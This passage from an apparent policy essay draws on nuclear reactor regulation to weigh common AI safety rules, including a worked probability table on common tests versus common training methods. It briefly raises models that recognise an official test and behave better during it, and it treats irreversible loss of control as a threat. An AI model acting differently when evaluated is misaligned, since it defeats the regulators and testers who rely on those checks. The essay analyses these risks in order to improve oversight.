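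Rivalry was weaker in nuclear power than it is in AI. A Russian plant and an American plant do not sell electricity to the same homes, so their engineers can exchange safety advice without helping a competitor. Every operator also knew that another accident could turn the public against the whole industry. AI companies share that fear, but they compete for the same customers and treat as trade secrets much of what an inspector would need to see. The nuclear institutions also took shape as the Cold War was ending, while the United States is now tightening its restrictions on China.

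The largest difference between reactors and AI may be that the world survived Chernobyl and could learn from it. Reactors run for decades, so engineers had time to apply the lessons. AI developers replace their best models within months, and if the first great failure is an irreversible loss of control, no one will be able to fix the systems afterwards. The reactor case therefore supports inspection and common minimum standards most strongly for failures that people can survive.

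### Could common rules make every system fail together?

Common rules could cause many AI systems to fail for the same reason. France built most of its nuclear reactors in a few standard series, which saved money and let engineers apply what they learned at one plant to others. In late 2021, its power company, EDF, found cracks in the pipes of a reactor at Civaux and had to check other reactors for the same fault. By the spring of 2022, twelve of its 56 reactors were out of service because of the problem.

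The Fukushima accident shows how differing designs can help. The tsunami disabled most of the plant's emergency diesel generators, many of which were in basements and relied on seawater for cooling. An air-cooled generator at the sixth reactor survived, and the staff used it to keep the fifth and sixth reactors safe.

Requiring every AI developer to use the same training method would carry the French risk. Requiring every model to pass the same test would carry less of it, because the designs could still differ. To illustrate with invented numbers, take the earlier example of five independent projects, each with a 5 per cent risk. Suppose a compulsory test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the kind of flaw these systems have, and otherwise misses it in all of them. The chance that at least one unsafe system passes is then about 4.5 per cent. Suppose instead that a compulsory training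 method cuts each project's risk to 2 per cent but makes them all safe or unsafe together. The chance of any unsafe system falls to 2 per cent, but all five would be unsafe at once.

| Common rule | At least one unsafe system released | All five unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| Same test, free designs | 4.5% | 1 in 16 million |
| Same training method | 2% | 1 in 50 |

In this example, the test improves on having no rule in both columns, even though it misses the same flaws in every system. The common method makes it even less likely that any system is unsafe, but far more likely that all five are. If a catastrophe is certain when all five are unsafe, the common method is the safer choice only if the chance of catastrophe is above about 44 per cent when some systems are unsafe and others are safe. Someone who thinks attack easily beats defence could therefore reasonably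 prefer the common method.

The common test loses its advantage if developers stop looking for dangers it doesn't cover. They may drop their own tests once they have an official pass, or train their models on questions like the official ones. If models recognise the test and behave better during it, regulators in every country would miss the same dangers. Regulators can reduce these problems by keeping some questions secret, changing them often and having several institutes design tests separately. They should also treat the common test as a minimum and require each developer to look for dangers specific to its own design.

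A minimum of this kind should specify the result and leave the method open. For example, a rule that a model must not give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon could apply to both a chatbot in California and a robot in Wuhan, though testers would need different experiments for each. Requiring developers to monitor a model's written reasoning would suit only some designs, and might make the others seem safer than they are.

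A fixed minimum would also stop developers from reducing scrutiny because a rival has released a model, as DeepSeek's policy allows. But to cover the incidents at Anthropic and AISI, the rule would have to apply before a developer gives a model internet access for internal tests, not only before release.
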